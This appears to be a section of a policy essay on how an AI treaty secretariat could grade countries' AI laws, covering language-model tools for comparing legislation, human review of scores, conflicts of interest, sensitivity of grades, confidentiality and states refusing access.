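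There are few good tests for comparing laws across countries. *GraphCompliance* (2025) lists a benchmark that pairs EU directives with British legislation, but it matches whole documents, so it is of little use for finding a missing clause. *Bridging National and International Legal Data* (2026) presents a prototype that matches provisions of Japanese, Korean and French law but, according to its conclusion, still lacks a large set of examples labelled by experts. An AI treaty's secretariat could produce such a set by having lawyers mark the first 20 countries' laws by hand and publishing the results.

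Sartor and Dal Pont found that the existing tools for checking transposition offer limited help in a few areas of law and have not yet been used in practice. They expect more from current language models, which could translate national laws, find the relevant provisions, compare all countries' versions and draft tables of correspondences. For an AI treaty, the software could also monitor official journals for amendments that should trigger a review, and find similar clauses that received different marks so that the assessors could explain or correct the difference.

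People should still decide the grades. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) describes a system that scores texts against 13 Canadian legal instruments, including federal and provincial ones, and sends low-scoring texts to a human reviewer. This is a sensible way to save time, but a bad text that wrongly scores high never reaches the reviewer. Treaty reviewers should also check a random sample of the high-scoring texts.

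AI laws pose an additional problem. A few American and Chinese companies supply most of the leading models, as Sartor and Dal Pont note, so a developer's own product might help to grade the law that regulates it. A rival government would have good reason to object. The secretariat could run two models with public weights, from different countries, on its own computers and have lawyers examine every disagreement.

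### Objections to grading AI laws

Numbers can make the method look more exact than it is. A score of 2.33 depends on judgements about words such as "minor", which another team might have made differently. Reviewers should therefore test how much each judgement affects the overall grade. In the earlier example, States A and C keep their overall grades if any single duty grade moves by one step. State B falls to partially compliant if its grade for inspection or penalties drops by one step, but no other one-step change affects its overall grade. A second team should check those two grades independently before publication. Reviewers should not publish the decimals or rank countries by them, because they are only a step in the calculation.

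Grading might also lead governments to copy a model law that they can't apply. The separate grade for practice should expose this. But copying is riskier for AI laws than for money-laundering laws, because nobody yet knows which AI rules work best. If every country adopts the same law to get a good grade, they may all make the same mistake and have no other law to compare theirs with.

This objection is strong against a treaty that prescribes in detail how developers must make models safe, but weaker against the six duties here. Most of these duties help a government find out what developers are doing and act on it, and governments would need that information under almost any approach to AI safety. The treaty should let countries' rules on safety itself vary more, at least until there is evidence about those rules.

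Keeping sensitive information secret is the hardest problem. A review of practice could reveal when a developer plans its next large training run or how well it protects its models. Even a legal review reveals something, since developers can see from a published gap where the rules are weakest. Reviewers can limit the harm by working mostly from public laws, reading sensitive files only inside the country under review, and never handling the models themselves. They could also give a government a few months to close a dangerous gap before publishing it.

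A state with a leading developer might still refuse to show its files to foreign reviewers. Under FATF's rule, if a country doesn't supply the evidence, assessors can only conclude that its system is not effective. An AI regime that applied this rule to its most powerful members might lose them. It could instead write "not assessed", which is more accurate when the reviewers have seen nothing. But it should then treat the state as having no satisfactory grade for practice, or every government with something to hide would also refuse access.
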